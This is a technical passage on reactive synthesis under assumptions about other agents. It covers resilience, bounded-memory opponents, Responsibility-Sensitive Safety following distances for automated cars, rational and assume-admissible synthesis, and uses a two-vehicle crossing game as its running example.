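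There may be no single weakest assumption, as the crossing game shows. A can wait and follow if it assumes that B goes in round 1, or go first if it assumes that B waits. Either assumption is sufficient, but an assumption weaker than both would have to allow B to do either in round 1, and A would not know whether to go or wait.

The algorithm of Chatterjee and colleagues works on a graph of the game in two steps. It first finds the states from which the system and the environment could still satisfy the specification by cooperating, and forbids every environment move that leaves this set. This takes polynomial time. It then adds fairness conditions, which require the environment to take certain moves infinitely often if it has infinitely many chances to do so. Finding the smallest set of these conditions is NP-hard. For some common kinds of goal, however, it takes only polynomial time to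 find a set from which removing any condition would make the specification unrealizable again.

To apply the method to the crossing game, we have A commit to its move in each round before B replies. This is no worse for B than the worst case already allows. The two vehicles can still cooperate in every state except a crash, so the first step forbids B from going in any round when A goes and both still have to cross. Under this assumption, go-first guarantees φ, so the second step adds nothing.

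The result is a valid assumption, but it makes B responsible for avoiding every crash. The calculation uses only A's specification and the rules of the game, so it cannot show whether actual drivers give way. That information has to come from elsewhere. One method described in *Synthesizing Approximate Implementations for Unrealizable Specifications* (2020) draws on users' scenarios and a library of templates, and strengthens the assumption step by step in response to counterstrategies. A's designer should also consider what happens if an assumption is false. If A uses go-first and B does not give way, the vehicles crash, but if A uses yield and B never goes, A only waits.

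### Tolerating occasional violations

An opponent that usually keeps to an assumption may still break it occasionally. Ehlers and Topcu developed a method for building systems that tolerate such violations, which they call k-resilient systems. As Bloem and colleagues explain, a k-resilient system still meets its guarantees if the environment breaks the safety assumptions at most k times between periods without violations, as long as those periods are long enough for the system to recover. *DCSYNTH* (2017) defines a recovery period as any stretch of at least b steps without a violation.

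Suppose that in each round of the crossing game A receives a radio message about whether B is across, and that A's designer assumes the messages are true. As before, a single false message can cause a crash. If A waits for k + 1 "across" messages before going, it waits longer but is safe as long as no more than k of them are false. This is because at least one must then be true, and once B is across it stays across.

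When tolerating more violations of one assumption means tolerating fewer of another, the method of Ehlers and Topcu gives the designer all the best compromises. An unexpectedly high tolerance can also reveal a mistake in the specification. In *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (2014), a robot must reach a goal region without hitting an obstacle, under assumptions about how its position changes. An automated analysis found that the controller could tolerate five violations. The expected number was one, because the goal region is one cell from the obstacle. Adding another guarantee to the specification reduced the tolerance to one.

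Resilience extends the opponent set by a fixed amount. An opponent that breaks the assumption k + 1 times in quick succession is still outside the set, and the method does not require the system to do its best against such an opponent. An engineer who wants the system to respond in this case can add runtime monitoring, which checks during operation whether the assumptions still hold.

### Opponents with limited memory

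Designers can also assume a limit on how complicated an opponent's behaviour is, without specifying which actions it will take or avoid. Kupferman, Lustig, Vardi and Yannakakis introduced the problem of building a system that works against every opponent with at most k memory states. Such an opponent's action depends only on its current state, which changes in response to the system's actions.

*Adapting to the Behavior of Environments with Bounded Memory* (Raju, Ehlers and Topcu, 2021) uses the example of a robot that shares a workspace with a human. The robot must keep out of the human's way and sometimes recharge by staying at one of three stations for two steps in a row. In the worst case, the human always moves into the robot's lane and the robot never recharges. But the human needs one memory state for each lane they block and another to return to the starting position, so they can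 block at most two stations with three states and need a fourth to block all three.

The limit on the opponent's memory gives the robot a reason to learn from what it sees. An unrestricted opponent can change its behaviour at any time, so the robot can't predict its future behaviour from its past behaviour. Against an opponent with k states, the robot can act on one hypothesis about the opponent until an observation contradicts it, and then try the next.

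In the crossing game, φ becomes realizable if B's memory is limited to k states. A waits for k rounds, follows B if B goes during that time, and otherwise goes in round k + 1. B receives the same input every round while A waits, so within k rounds it has been in every state it can reach while A keeps waiting. If B has not gone by then, it will still be waiting in round k + 1, and A can cross safely. A cannot safely go first in an earlier round, because for every round up to k there is a B with k states that first goes in that round.

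This guarantee depends heavily on the number k. If B has just one more state, it can count k rounds and then go at the same time as A. It is hard to see how a designer could establish such a number for a human driver, though it may be possible for a simple machine whose program is available.

The general problem also takes a lot of computation to solve. The algorithm of Kupferman and her co-authors takes doubly exponential time in the number of states, and Raju and colleagues prove that the problem is PSPACE-hard, so it is unlikely that any algorithm will be practical for large opponents. Much of the difficulty is in finding experiments that let the system learn about its opponent without ruining its chances of success. The problem is easier if no action can ruin those chances, as in the robot's workspace. Checking for this property is co-NP-complete, so engineers can use fast solvers for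 logical formulas. The crossing game lacks the property because A could go first to test whether B gives way, and a crash would end the game.

### How hard the car ahead can brake

An automated car must assume limits on what other drivers do in order to drive at all. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) considers a car with others on all sides on a multi-lane highway. The car cannot ensure that none of them hits it, and a car that avoided all such situations could not use the highway. The paper's model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), therefore requires that an automated car never cause an accident, and lets it make reasonable assumptions about other drivers.

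The simplest case is a car following another on a single lane. The following distance is safe if the rear car can always stop in time when the front car suddenly brakes. The rear car needs some time to respond, and in the worst case it accelerates until then. The smallest safe distance is

d = max(0, v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2c)),

where v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, a is the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time, b is the least it brakes afterwards, and c is the most the front car brakes. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it responds, and the third gives its braking distance. The last term is the front car's braking distance. Braun (2018), in *Minimum safe distance*, published a correction of a small error in the original derivation. The formula as given here follows from the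 ordinary physics of two braking cars, provided that c is at least as large as b.

Suppose both cars are driving at 30 m/s (108 km/h). The rear car has a response time of 1 s, during which it accelerates at up to 3 m/s², and then brakes at no less than 4 m/s². It can travel 31.5 m before it responds, reaching 33 m/s, and another 136.1 m before it stops. If the front car could stop instantly, the gap would have to be the full 167.6 m. If the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s², it travels at least 56.3 m before stopping, so the gap can be that much shorter. The last column of the table shows how many cars per hour could pass along one lane if each were 5 m long and kept exactly the required gap.

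| Assumed limit on the front car's braking | Safe gap | Gap in seconds | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, it can stop instantly | 168 m | 5.6 | about 630 |
| 8 m/s² | 111 m | 3.7 | about 930 |
| 4 m/s² | 55 m | 1.8 | about 1,800 |

A stronger assumption thus nearly triples the road's capacity, but it also leaves out more of what the front car might do. Suppose the rear car keeps a gap of 55 m because it assumes the front car will brake at no more than 4 m/s², and the front car then brakes at 8 m/s². If the rear car accelerates and brakes exactly as the formula allows, it hits the stationary front car at about 21 m/s (76 km/h).

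RSS uses the distance in a rule called the proper response. When the gap becomes unsafe, the rear car may accelerate within its limit during the response time, and must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction, from one safe moment to the next, that a car following this rule never hits the car in front, as long as that car doesn't reverse or brake harder than c. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies this part of the model. A car with several neighbours can work out its proper response to each one and obey the strictest.

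The rule avoids the loophole in the plain implication because the front car's driver can normally keep to the braking limit whatever the rear car does. But a front car that runs into an obstacle can stop much faster than its brakes allow, and the proof does not cover that case. RSS also requires a car to avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another one, even if someone else is to blame for the danger.

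An RSS proof needs constraints on every vehicle in the scenario, not only on the automated one, as *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) explains. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) compares a collision caused by another driver's reckless cut-in to one caused by a comet, in that the automated car is responsible for neither. This may settle who is to blame, but it doesn't protect the passengers from the collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that there would be no accidents if every road user kept to the assumptions and responded properly.

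### Who chooses the limits

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the rear car cannot know exactly how hard the front car can brake. Assuming a high limit is more likely to be correct but makes the rear car drive very defensively. They want regulators to set the values, which could differ between human and automated drivers, and between dry, wet and icy roads.

The closest thing to a common rule is IEEE 2846, a technical standard published in April 2022 and listed as active (IEEE, 2022). It defines a minimum set of assumptions about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users that developers of automated driving systems must consider in their safety models. IEEE's working group states that the standard does not cover errors in perception and prediction or guarantee the safety of the overall system. A separate recommended practice, IEEE 3321, gives developers guidance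 on finding and validating values for these assumptions.

In its May 2026 status report, IEEE (2026) announced an amendment to the standard, 2846a, which covers additional scenarios and road users. The approved draft was already on sale, and IEEE planned to reissue it formally in the summer. All eight voting members of the working group were companies, including Waymo, Zoox, Nvidia and Uber, while regulators attended occasionally as observers. So far, the industry has done much of the work that the RSS proposal intended for regulators.

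Critics doubt that any fixed set of values can be both safe and practical. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) applies RSS to a car following another and finds that widely varying and uncertain conditions make it hard to guarantee safety while leaving the car enough freedom to drive. For example, the safe gap in the case above would grow from 111 m to about 248 m if ice reduced the rear car's braking from 4 to 2 m/s² while the front car was still on dry road and could brake at 8 m/s². *VLM-CASE* (2026) cites calibration studies in which values matched to average human driving could be too lax for bad conditions and too cautious for normal ones.

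Estimating the limits during the drive avoids some of this caution but introduces new errors. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (2022) considers a car that estimates the grip of the car in front. The dangerous mistake is to underestimate that grip, because the rear car then expects the front car to brake more gently than it can, and follows too closely. On a level road, a friction coefficient of 0.4 limits braking to about 4 m/s², and 0.8 limits it to about 8 m/s². A rear car that estimated 0.4 when the true coefficient was 0.8 would keep a gap of 55 m when it needed 111 m.

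*SafeCast* (2025) infers the braking and acceleration limits of other vehicles from their recent movements, partly to avoid excessive caution. This adapts the limits to the traffic, but a driver who has braked gently for the past few minutes may still brake as hard as the car allows when a child runs into the road.

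## Assuming the others play an equilibrium

A designer needs measurements of how hard other drivers brake before assuming a limit on it. Without them, the designer may still know what the other agents want and try to predict their behaviour from that. Brice (2025), in *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games*, compares a hospital lift with a self-driving car. The lift should reach every requested floor even if a mischievous child keeps pressing one button, so its designer should consider every possible behaviour. But if the car had to allow for every driver in the world conspiring to kill its passenger, it would be best to leave it locked in a garage. For systems like the car, Brice treats the other agents as pursuing their own goals.

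### Two forms of rational synthesis

As before, σ is the system's strategy and τ is the opponents'. E(σ) now contains every τ that is a Nash equilibrium among the opponents when σ is fixed. If there is only one opponent, E(σ) is the set of its best responses to σ.

In the original problem defined by Fisman and colleagues, the designer looks for a strategy for the system together with strategies to suggest to the opponents. The suggested strategies must be in equilibrium, and the resulting run must satisfy the specification:

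∃σ ∃τ (τ ∈ E(σ) and the run of σ against τ satisfies φ).

The designer relies on the opponents to follow the suggestion because none of them can do better by departing from it alone. Kupferman, Perelli and Vardi (2016), in *Synthesis with rational environments*, call this form cooperative and consider it too optimistic for many settings. A rational agent may choose a different strategy that is just as good for it, and sometimes the designer has no way to communicate a suggestion at all. In their own version, now usually called non-cooperative rational synthesis, the designer chooses only σ, and the specification must hold in every equilibrium:

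∃σ ∀τ (if τ ∈ E(σ), then the run of σ against τ satisfies φ).

Rational verification is the corresponding check for a system that already exists. The strategy σ is given, so only the second quantifier remains:

∀τ (if τ ∈ E(σ), then the run of σ against τ satisfies φ).

Brice checks this by building σ into the rules of the game, so the system has no choices left to make. The system fails the check exactly when the resulting game has an equilibrium whose run violates φ. If the design leaves some choices open, Brice gives them to an extra player called Demon. Demon receives the same payoff whatever happens, so in an equilibrium it may make any of these choices, including the worst ones for the system.

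When goals are temporal-logic formulas, both forms of synthesis take doubly exponential time in the worst case, as ordinary synthesis does. Bruyère and Raskin prove that rational verification is coNP-complete when each agent wants to reach a target at the lowest cost.

### Many solutions to the crossing game

The specification φ requires A to cross without a crash. In the worst case, no strategy of A guarantees φ. If B is rational and knows A's strategy, both go-first and yield guarantee it, because B will let A cross if A goes first and will cross ahead of A if A yields. Both strategies therefore solve the non-cooperative problem, so assuming that B is rational makes φ realizable, although it is unrealizable in the worst case.

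Many other strategies solve it too. For instance, A could wait for six rounds and then go in round 7 even if B might go at the same time. A rational B that knew this would cross earlier or let A go first in round 7. More generally, B can always cross unharmed if it knows A's strategy, so all its best responses avoid a crash. A can then fail only by never crossing after B has crossed, so the solutions are exactly the strategies with which A always goes eventually if B crosses first.

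A synthesis tool that looks only for a solution may return yield or any of the others. All of them satisfy φ against a rational B, but most rely on B to avoid the crash. Yield is the only one that is safe whatever B does.

### When both vehicles go first

Suppose one company builds A and another builds B. Both solve the non-cooperative problem and choose go-first. Each company has a correct proof that its vehicle will cross safely if the other responds rationally. When the vehicles meet, they crash in round 1.

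Neither proof covers this encounter, so the two do not contradict each other. A's guarantee holds only for strategies of B that are best responses to A's go-first, and B's go-first is not one of them. The same is true of B's guarantee, with the roles reversed. Non-cooperative synthesis assumes that the system announces its strategy and the others respond. Only one of the two vehicles can announce first, but each company has assumed that its own does.

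If both companies choose yield instead, the vehicles wait forever. This is also a failure, although an operator can still do something about it.

The problem remains even if both vehicles run the same program. Until one crosses, two identical deterministic vehicles see the same events with the roles reversed, so they make the same choice in every round. Either both first go in the same round, or neither ever crosses. Therefore, no deterministic strategy for the crossing game succeeds against a copy of itself, although many solve the non-cooperative problem.

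The vehicles need something that distinguishes them, such as random choices. If each vehicle goes with probability p in every round until one of them has crossed, the probability that they eventually crash is p/(2 − p). With p = 1%, the probability of a crash is about 0.5%, and it takes about 50 rounds on average until at least one vehicle goes.

A published standard is a better answer to the collision. Fisman and colleagues give the example of a protocol published by an authority such as IEEE. A programmer who implements it tends to assume that the programs at the other end implement it too. If the protocol is a Nash equilibrium, no programmer has an incentive to be the only one who departs from it. At the crossing, a rule that the vehicle on the right goes first would be such a standard, since it requires one vehicle to go first and the other to yield.

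The cooperative form is much more reasonable when a standard specifies which equilibrium to play, because finding one good equilibrium is then enough. But both vehicles have to be programmed with the rule and identify the same vehicle as the one on the right. If a faulty sensor makes each vehicle identify itself as having priority, both will go first, as can happen without the standard.

### Several equilibria

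Even when everyone knows the system's strategy, the opponents may settle on an equilibrium that the designer did not want. Kupferman and colleagues show this with a variant of the file-sharing example in which the system controls when two agents can download. Each agent wants to download infinitely often. The system's specification requires both agents to upload infinitely often and allows an agent to download only if the other uploaded in the previous step.

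Suppose the system permits every download that this rule allows. It can suggest that both agents start by uploading and then copy each other, as in the earlier example. This is an equilibrium in which everyone succeeds, so the cooperative problem has a solution. But there is also an equilibrium in which neither agent ever uploads, because an agent that started uploading alone would help only the other agent and still have nothing to download.

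Kupferman and colleagues conclude that the non-cooperative problem has no solution in this example. That is correct if the system must obey the download rule in every run, for instance because there is no file to download until the other agent has uploaded one. However, their formula makes the rule part of the system's goal, and the non-cooperative form requires the system to achieve that goal only in equilibrium, so the system may break the rule outside equilibrium. Suppose that, from the second step onwards, the system lets an agent download exactly when that agent has uploaded in every step so far, whatever the other agent has done.

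Each agent can now reach its goal alone by always uploading, and cannot reach it in any other way. In every equilibrium, both agents therefore always upload and the system never breaks the rule, so the bad equilibrium is gone. However, this guarantee against rational agents depends on the system violating its own specification when an agent is irrational. If an irrational agent refuses to upload while the other keeps uploading, the system breaks the rule in every step from then on.

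The designer can sometimes respond to a bad equilibrium by changing the incentives. Fisman and colleagues relate rational synthesis to mechanism design, a branch of economics that studies how to set the rules of a game so that rational players bring about a desired outcome.

The non-cooperative form covers every equilibrium, but it assumes that the opponents all play the same one. Suppose a third vehicle, C, arrives at the crossing with the same goal as B, and A waits until both have crossed. B and C have one equilibrium in which B goes first and C follows, and another in which they go in the opposite order. Both cross in every equilibrium, so A can cross after them, and its strategy solves the non-cooperative problem. But B might play its strategy from the first equilibrium while C plays its strategy from the second. Those two strategies together are not an equilibrium. Both vehicles go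 in round 1 and crash, and A never crosses.

A standard can also help here by specifying which equilibrium B and C should choose. The agents also wouldn't need to coordinate if each had a dominant strategy, one that does at least as well as any alternative whatever the others do. Both forms of rational synthesis can use dominant strategies in place of Nash equilibria. But many games, including the crossing game, have none. B has a successful reply to every strategy of A, so a dominant strategy would have to get B across against all of them, and no strategy does.

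### Agents that have nothing left to gain

In the simplest version of rational synthesis, an agent's payoff is 1 if it achieves its goal and 0 otherwise. An agent that cannot achieve its goal gets 0 whatever it does, so every action is a best response and, as Kupferman and colleagues point out, the agent has no incentive to follow any particular strategy.

In the crossing game, this problem does not arise as long as B can take its time. But suppose B only wants to be across by the end of round 1. If A goes first, B misses its deadline if it waits and crashes if it goes. Both outcomes are worth 0 to B, so driving into A is a best response, and go-first no longer solves the non-cooperative problem. Yield still does, because B can then meet its deadline, and in all its best responses it goes in round 1.

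Agents can also be indifferent because they have several ways to succeed. In another example from Kupferman and colleagues, the system needs a certain signal from an agent, but the agent achieves its goal by sending either that signal or another one. Sending only the other signal is a dominant strategy for the agent, and if it does so, the system fails. At the extreme, every run satisfies an agent's goal, so all its strategies are best responses, and non-cooperative synthesis against it is the same as synthesis for the worst case.

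The two forms of rational synthesis differ in how they treat agents that are indifferent between several best responses. The cooperative form lets the designer pick whichever best response suits the system, while the non-cooperative form requires the system to succeed against all of them. A designer who finds the non-cooperative requirement too strict needs to specify the agents' goals in more detail.

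Kupferman and colleagues therefore let goals have graded rewards. An agent's goal is then a list of temporal-logic formulas and a function that assigns a whole number to each combination of formulas that a run could satisfy. B's list might contain "B is across after round 1" and "there is never a crash". The reward could be 1 if both are true, 0 if B is late but unharmed, and −9 if there is a crash. If A plays go-first, all of B's best responses now involve waiting in round 1, so A is safe again.

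Graded rewards remove the problem, but the designer now has to know how B ranks its failures. This ranking made no difference in the original crossing game, because B could always get across if it knew A's strategy.

### Threats that nobody would carry out

A strategy includes plans for situations that may never arise. These plans can affect what other agents do, but the definition of a Nash equilibrium does not require them to be rational. Fisman and colleagues explain this with the ultimatum game, in which the first player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the second accepts or rejects. If the second rejects, neither gets anything. There is a Nash equilibrium in which the first player demands the whole sum and the second rejects every proposal. The first player cannot gain by offering a share, because the second plans to reject that too. But if the first player did offer half, the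 second would do better to accept.

A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a choice of strategies that forms a Nash equilibrium after every possible history of the game, including histories that these strategies never produce. This requirement rules out the second player's plan, because after an offer of half the money, that player would do better to accept.

*The Non-Cooperative Rational Synthesis Problem for Subgame Perfect Equilibria and ω-regular Objectives* (Bruyère, Raskin and colleagues, 2024) applies subgame-perfect equilibrium to systems that commit to a strategy σ. The opponents' strategies must form an equilibrium after every history that can occur while the system plays σ. The system does not have to be rational in this sense, since its designer has fixed its strategy. If there is only one opponent and goals are yes-or-no, Nash and subgame-perfect responses lead to the same runs, because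 the opponent has nobody to threaten.

With two opponents, the difference can determine whether a system meets its specification. Suppose A waits until both B and C have crossed. B is an ambulance, and A's specification now also requires B to cross before C. In each round, C sees B's move before choosing its own. For both B and C, crossing first is worth 2, crossing second 1, never crossing 0, and crashing −9.

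In one Nash equilibrium, C plans to go in round 1 whatever B does. B therefore waits and crosses second, which violates A's specification. B has no reason to deviate because it would crash if it went, and C already has its best possible result. But C's plan depends on a threat that it would not carry out. If B did go, C could get 1 by waiting and following, instead of −9 by crashing. In every subgame-perfect equilibrium, B goes first, C follows, and A crosses last. A's strategy therefore satisfies its specification against subgame-perfect opponents, but not in all Nash equilibria.

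This argument relies on C's graded rewards. If C cared only about crossing before B, it would be indifferent between crashing into B and waiting once B had gone, so the threat could be part of a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

In the non-cooperative form, excluding empty threats makes the guarantee easier to obtain but weaker. Every subgame-perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium, so a system that succeeds against all Nash equilibria also succeeds against all subgame-perfect ones. In the cooperative form, subgame perfection is a stricter requirement, because the designer must find a suggestion that contains no empty threats. Subgame perfection also requires agents to keep expecting rational behaviour from one another after a history that only irrational behaviour could have produced.

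Bruyère and colleagues search for a suitable σ by constructing a game with three players. The first proposes the system's moves. The second, called the challenger, proposes the opponents' moves and tries to produce a subgame-perfect response that makes the system fail. The third can replace any of the challenger's moves to show that an opponent would gain by deviating. The system must commit to its strategy in advance, so the first player cannot see which of the other two chose a move. Otherwise it could adapt the system's strategy to that information.

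### The temptation of chaos

When the opponents have no rational response to σ, the non-cooperative condition holds vacuously, whatever the specification. Brice calls this the temptation of chaos.

His example is a game in which each agent receives a reward at every step and wants the highest possible long-run average. The system makes no choices and always receives 0. Rational verification nevertheless confirms that the system is guaranteed an average above 1, because the other agents have no subgame-perfect equilibrium.

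Agents with simple goals can also lack an equilibrium if they choose at the same time and may not randomize. Suppose B and C each choose one of two lanes, B wants them to be in the same lane, and C wants them to be in different lanes. If they choose the same lane, C would do better by switching, and if they choose different lanes, B would. No pair of deterministic strategies is therefore a Nash equilibrium, so every strategy of A solves the non-cooperative problem, even if A's specification is impossible to satisfy.

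Brice shows that the system can also cause this situation itself. In one of his examples, the system's behavior makes another agent want to delay a certain move as long as possible, but not forever. Something similar could happen at the crossing if A yields and its owner pays B 1 − 1/k for going in round k, and nothing if it never goes. Whichever round B chooses, it would have earned more by going one round later, so it has no best response. A's designer can then "prove" that A will be across after round 1, although A won't start until B has crossed.

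A synthesis tool might find such a strategy even if nobody intended it. This resembles the loophole in Ass → Gua, where a system can meet its specification by making the assumption false. Here, the system does so by leaving its opponents no rational choice.

Brice fixes this by considering the responses that are as close to rational as possible. In an ε-equilibrium, no agent can gain more than ε by deviating alone, and in the subgame-perfect version this must be true after every history. When ε = 0, these are the ordinary equilibria. If there are none, the designer increases ε just enough for some to exist and requires the system to succeed against all of them. In Brice's example, the smallest such ε is 1, and the system can then guarantee only thresholds below 0, which is correct because it always receives 0.

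There may be no smallest ε. In the example with the payments, B can get arbitrarily close to the best possible reward by waiting long enough, but can never reach it. Brice's definition covers this case by considering what the system can guarantee as ε approaches 0. The designer then has to allow for a B that waits for a very long time, so the claim that A will be across after round 1 no longer holds.

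The repair can also bring back the worst case. In the two-lane example, payoffs are 0 or 1, and one agent can always gain 1 by switching. The smallest ε is therefore 1, but no agent can gain more than that, so every pair of strategies qualifies. A must then succeed against everything B and C could do. This is sensible, because the equilibrium assumption gives no information about what they will do.

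Many games do not need this repair. Bruyère and colleagues report that if the agents take turns and have yes-or-no goals, such as reaching a target, a subgame-perfect response exists for every strategy of the system. A single opponent with such a goal always has a best response, even if it chooses at the same time as the system, so the guarantees for go-first and yield in the crossing game are not empty. In other cases, the designer should check that E(σ) contains at least one equilibrium before relying on a proof about every equilibrium in it.

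### Small errors in the payoffs

If B knows that A will go first, it waits whether it considers a crash slightly bad or catastrophic. The exact payoffs matter once B is unsure what A will do. Consider a version of the crossing game that lasts only one round, in which B gets 1 for crossing, 0 for waiting and −9 for a crash. If B believes that A will yield with probability q, going is worth

q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−9) = 10q − 9

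on average. This is more than 0, the value of waiting, only if q is greater than 0.9. B therefore goes only if it is over 90% sure that A will yield. If a crash is worth −1 to B, going is worth 2q − 1, and B goes if it is over 50% sure. In general, if a crash is worth −c, B goes when q is greater than c/(1 + c).

| Value of a crash to B | B goes if it is more than this sure that A yields | Choice of a B that is 70% sure |
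|---|---|---|
| −1 | 50% | Go |
| −3 | 75% | Wait |
| −9 | 90% | Wait |
| −99 | 99% | Wait |

Suppose A's designer assumes that a crash is worth −9 to B, and knows that B is 70% sure that A will yield. Going would then be worth −2 to B, so the designer expects B to wait and lets A go. If a crash is actually worth −1 to B, going is worth 0.4, so B goes too and the vehicles crash. The designer was right that B is rational and wants to go without crashing, and right about what B believes, but overestimated how bad a crash is for B.

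If both vehicles have the same payoffs and play the equilibrium in which they choose at random, the payoffs also determine how often they crash. Each vehicle goes just often enough to make the other indifferent between going and waiting. If a crash is worth −9, each goes with probability 10%, and they crash 1% of the time. If a crash is worth −1, each goes half the time, and they crash 25% of the time.

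B's attitude to risk can have a similar effect. Brice also studies equilibria among agents that are extremely risk-averse or extremely risk-seeking. If B considered only the worst possible outcome, it would wait unless it was certain that A would yield, and if it considered only the best, it would go unless it was certain that A would go.

Designers can guard against such errors by using a range of payoffs instead of a single value. If A's designer knows only that a crash is worth between −1 and −9 to B, A should go first only when B is less than 50% sure that A will yield. A could try to ensure this by signalling that it is about to go, but this works only if B notices the signal and believes it. The designer still has to justify the range, because a B that hardly minds crashing would go even if it thought A was unlikely to yield. If A yields instead, an error in the designer's estimate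 of B's payoffs can leave A waiting but cannot cause a crash.

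## Weaker assumptions about the others' rationality

Equilibrium-based synthesis assumes that the opponents know or can predict the system's strategy and, if there are several of them, that they all settle on the same equilibrium. A designer can instead make the weaker assumption that each opponent avoids strategies that are plainly inferior for its own goal. An opponent can recognise such a strategy by comparing it with the alternatives, without predicting what anyone else will do.

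### Dominance and admissibility

One strategy dominates another if it achieves the agent's goal against every opponent that the other strategy succeeds against, and against at least one more. Formally, τ′ dominates τ for B when

- for every σ, if the run of σ against τ satisfies B's goal, so does the run of σ against τ′, and
- for some σ, the run against τ′ satisfies B's goal and the run against τ does not.

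A strategy is admissible if no other strategy dominates it. Suppose B waits for A to cross and then stays where it is forever. Following A across would be better for B whenever A crosses and would make no difference otherwise. Following therefore dominates staying, so staying is not admissible.

Dominance sometimes determines what an opponent will do. For example, the B that only wants to be across by the end of round 1 fails if it waits in round 1, whatever A does, and succeeds if it goes and A waits. Every admissible B of this kind therefore goes in round 1, so A can safely yield and follow. Yield was also the right choice under the equilibrium assumption, but this argument doesn't require B to know A's plan, as that one did.

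*Assume-Admissible Synthesis* (Brenguier, Raskin and Sankur, 2015) describes how to recognise admissible strategies in games where the players take turns. It assigns each state a value for the agent: 1 if the agent can enforce its goal from there, −1 if it would fail even with everyone's help, and 0 otherwise. An admissible strategy never makes a move that lowers this value. If the game stays at value 0 forever, the strategy must either achieve the goal or keep giving the others opportunities to help.

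When the players choose at the same time, an agent can't always avoid lowering the value. If B goes in round 1, the value for B becomes 1 when A waits and −1 when A goes. *Admissibility in Concurrent Games* (Basset et al., 2017) extends the theory to such games and proves that every player with a yes-or-no goal has at least one admissible strategy. A guarantee against all admissible opponents is therefore never vacuous, unlike a guarantee against all equilibria, which is vacuous when no equilibrium exists.

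### Winning against every admissible opponent

In assume-admissible synthesis, each player needs an admissible strategy that achieves the player's goal against every admissible strategy of the others. The opponent set E(σ) is therefore the set of admissible strategies, whatever σ is.

The main example in Brenguier and colleagues' paper is a scheduler that takes turns with its environment, which can request two tasks. The scheduler must run task 1 within its next two turns after a request, and task 2 on exactly the second turn. It must never run both at once. The environment's goal is to request each task infinitely often without repeating a request that is still pending.

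Neither side can enforce its goal in the worst case. If the environment constantly requests both tasks, the scheduler can't keep up, and if the scheduler never runs anything, the environment can't keep making requests without repeating a pending one. The admissible environments are exactly those that never repeat a pending request and always make another one eventually. The scheduler can meet its goal against them by running task 1 at its first turn if both requests arrived together, and otherwise running each task at the second turn. A clash could arise only if the environment requested task 2 again while it was still pending, which no admissible environment does.

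Other synthesis rules accept this scheduler, but they also accept a much worse one. The worse scheduler runs tasks only as long as the environment requests task 1, waits for it to run, requests task 2, waits again, and keeps repeating this sequence. If the environment ever departs from the sequence, the scheduler never runs another task. Brenguier and colleagues show that this scheduler solves both forms of rational synthesis, with Nash equilibria and with subgame-perfect equilibria. They point out that it makes little sense in an operating system whose environment is a device driver, because a driver may legitimately make its requests in another order. Assume-admissible synthesis rejects this scheduler because it fails with reasonable drivers.

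Requiring the system's own strategy to be admissible also stops the system from satisfying the implication Ass → Gua by making Ass fail. *Non-Zero Sum Games for Reactive Synthesis* (Brenguier, Clemente and colleagues, 2015) gives an example in which the system can move to a dead end where neither side can achieve its goal. The move satisfies the implication, but it is not admissible, because the system would do better by continuing and giving the environment a chance to cooperate. The environment could refuse to cooperate by staying in one state forever, but it would then miss its own goal, so that strategy isn't admissible either.

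The computation is manageable by the standards of the field. It takes polynomial time in the size of the game if each player wants to visit certain states infinitely often. For a more general class of goals about which states are visited infinitely often, the problem is PSPACE-complete.

### Why the solutions can be mixed

Brenguier and colleagues prove that if different companies build the players and each company picks any solution for its own player, the resulting system achieves every player's goal. This works because each strategy succeeds against all admissible opponents, and the other players' strategies are all admissible. The companies only have to agree on the rules of the game and the goals. The set of solutions is rectangular, meaning that it consists of all combinations of one strategy from each player's own set.

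The proof requires the strategies themselves to be admissible. Otherwise, two strategies could each succeed against all admissible opponents but have no guarantee against each other, because neither is admissible. This happened to the two vehicles that both went first after their companies had solved the non-cooperative problem.

Suppose that in a variant of the crossing game, B can see A's choice in each round before making its own, perhaps because it has very fast sensors and brakes. B can then enforce its goal by going only when A waits or has already crossed. Such a strategy succeeds against every A, so it dominates any strategy that fails against some A. B's admissible strategies are therefore exactly those that always get it across unharmed.

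A can go first against all of these, because B will not drive into it. A can also yield, because B has to go at some point if A keeps waiting. B can go the first time A waits or let ten rounds pass first. Any of these choices for A works with any of these choices for B. If B were a worst-case opponent, A would still have no guarantee, because the rules allow B to crash into it deliberately or wait forever.

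Rectangularity also limits the effect of changing one part of a system. If some players switch to other admissible strategies, they may no longer achieve their own goals, but the remaining players still achieve theirs. Engineers could therefore replace one component without rechecking the others, as long as the new component is admissible for the same goal.

### No solution in the crossing game

In the original game, where both vehicles choose at the same time, assume-admissible synthesis has no deterministic solution because B has too many admissible strategies. In each row of the table, B also follows A across if A goes first.

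| B's plan | Plan of A that makes B fail | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Go in round 1 | Go in round 1 | Crash |
| Go in round k if nobody has gone by then | The same, with the same k | Crash |
| Wait for A | Wait for B | Both wait forever |

Each of B's plans fails only when A has the same plan for the time before anyone has crossed. Any two of B's plans therefore fail against different versions of A, so neither dominates the other. This makes "wait for A" admissible, as well as "go in round k" for every k.

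A now has the same problem as in the worst case, because each of its plans fails if B has the same plan, and the assumption allows B to have it. The assumption rules out only a B that would stay behind after A has crossed, when B's actions no longer matter to A's goal.

We could also assume that B expects A to be admissible, that A knows this, and so on. The survey by Brenguier and colleagues describes the corresponding procedure, which removes all players' dominated strategies, then any that have become dominated among those left, and repeats until nothing changes. In the crossing game, it stops after the first step because each remaining plan of B still fails against exactly one remaining plan of A.

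Random choices do not produce a solution either. In the worst case, B can prevent certain success by going in some round k or by waiting for A, and all these strategies are admissible, even compared with randomized ones. Drawing a round at random from 1 to N still limits the risk of a crash to 1/N, the same limit as in the worst case.

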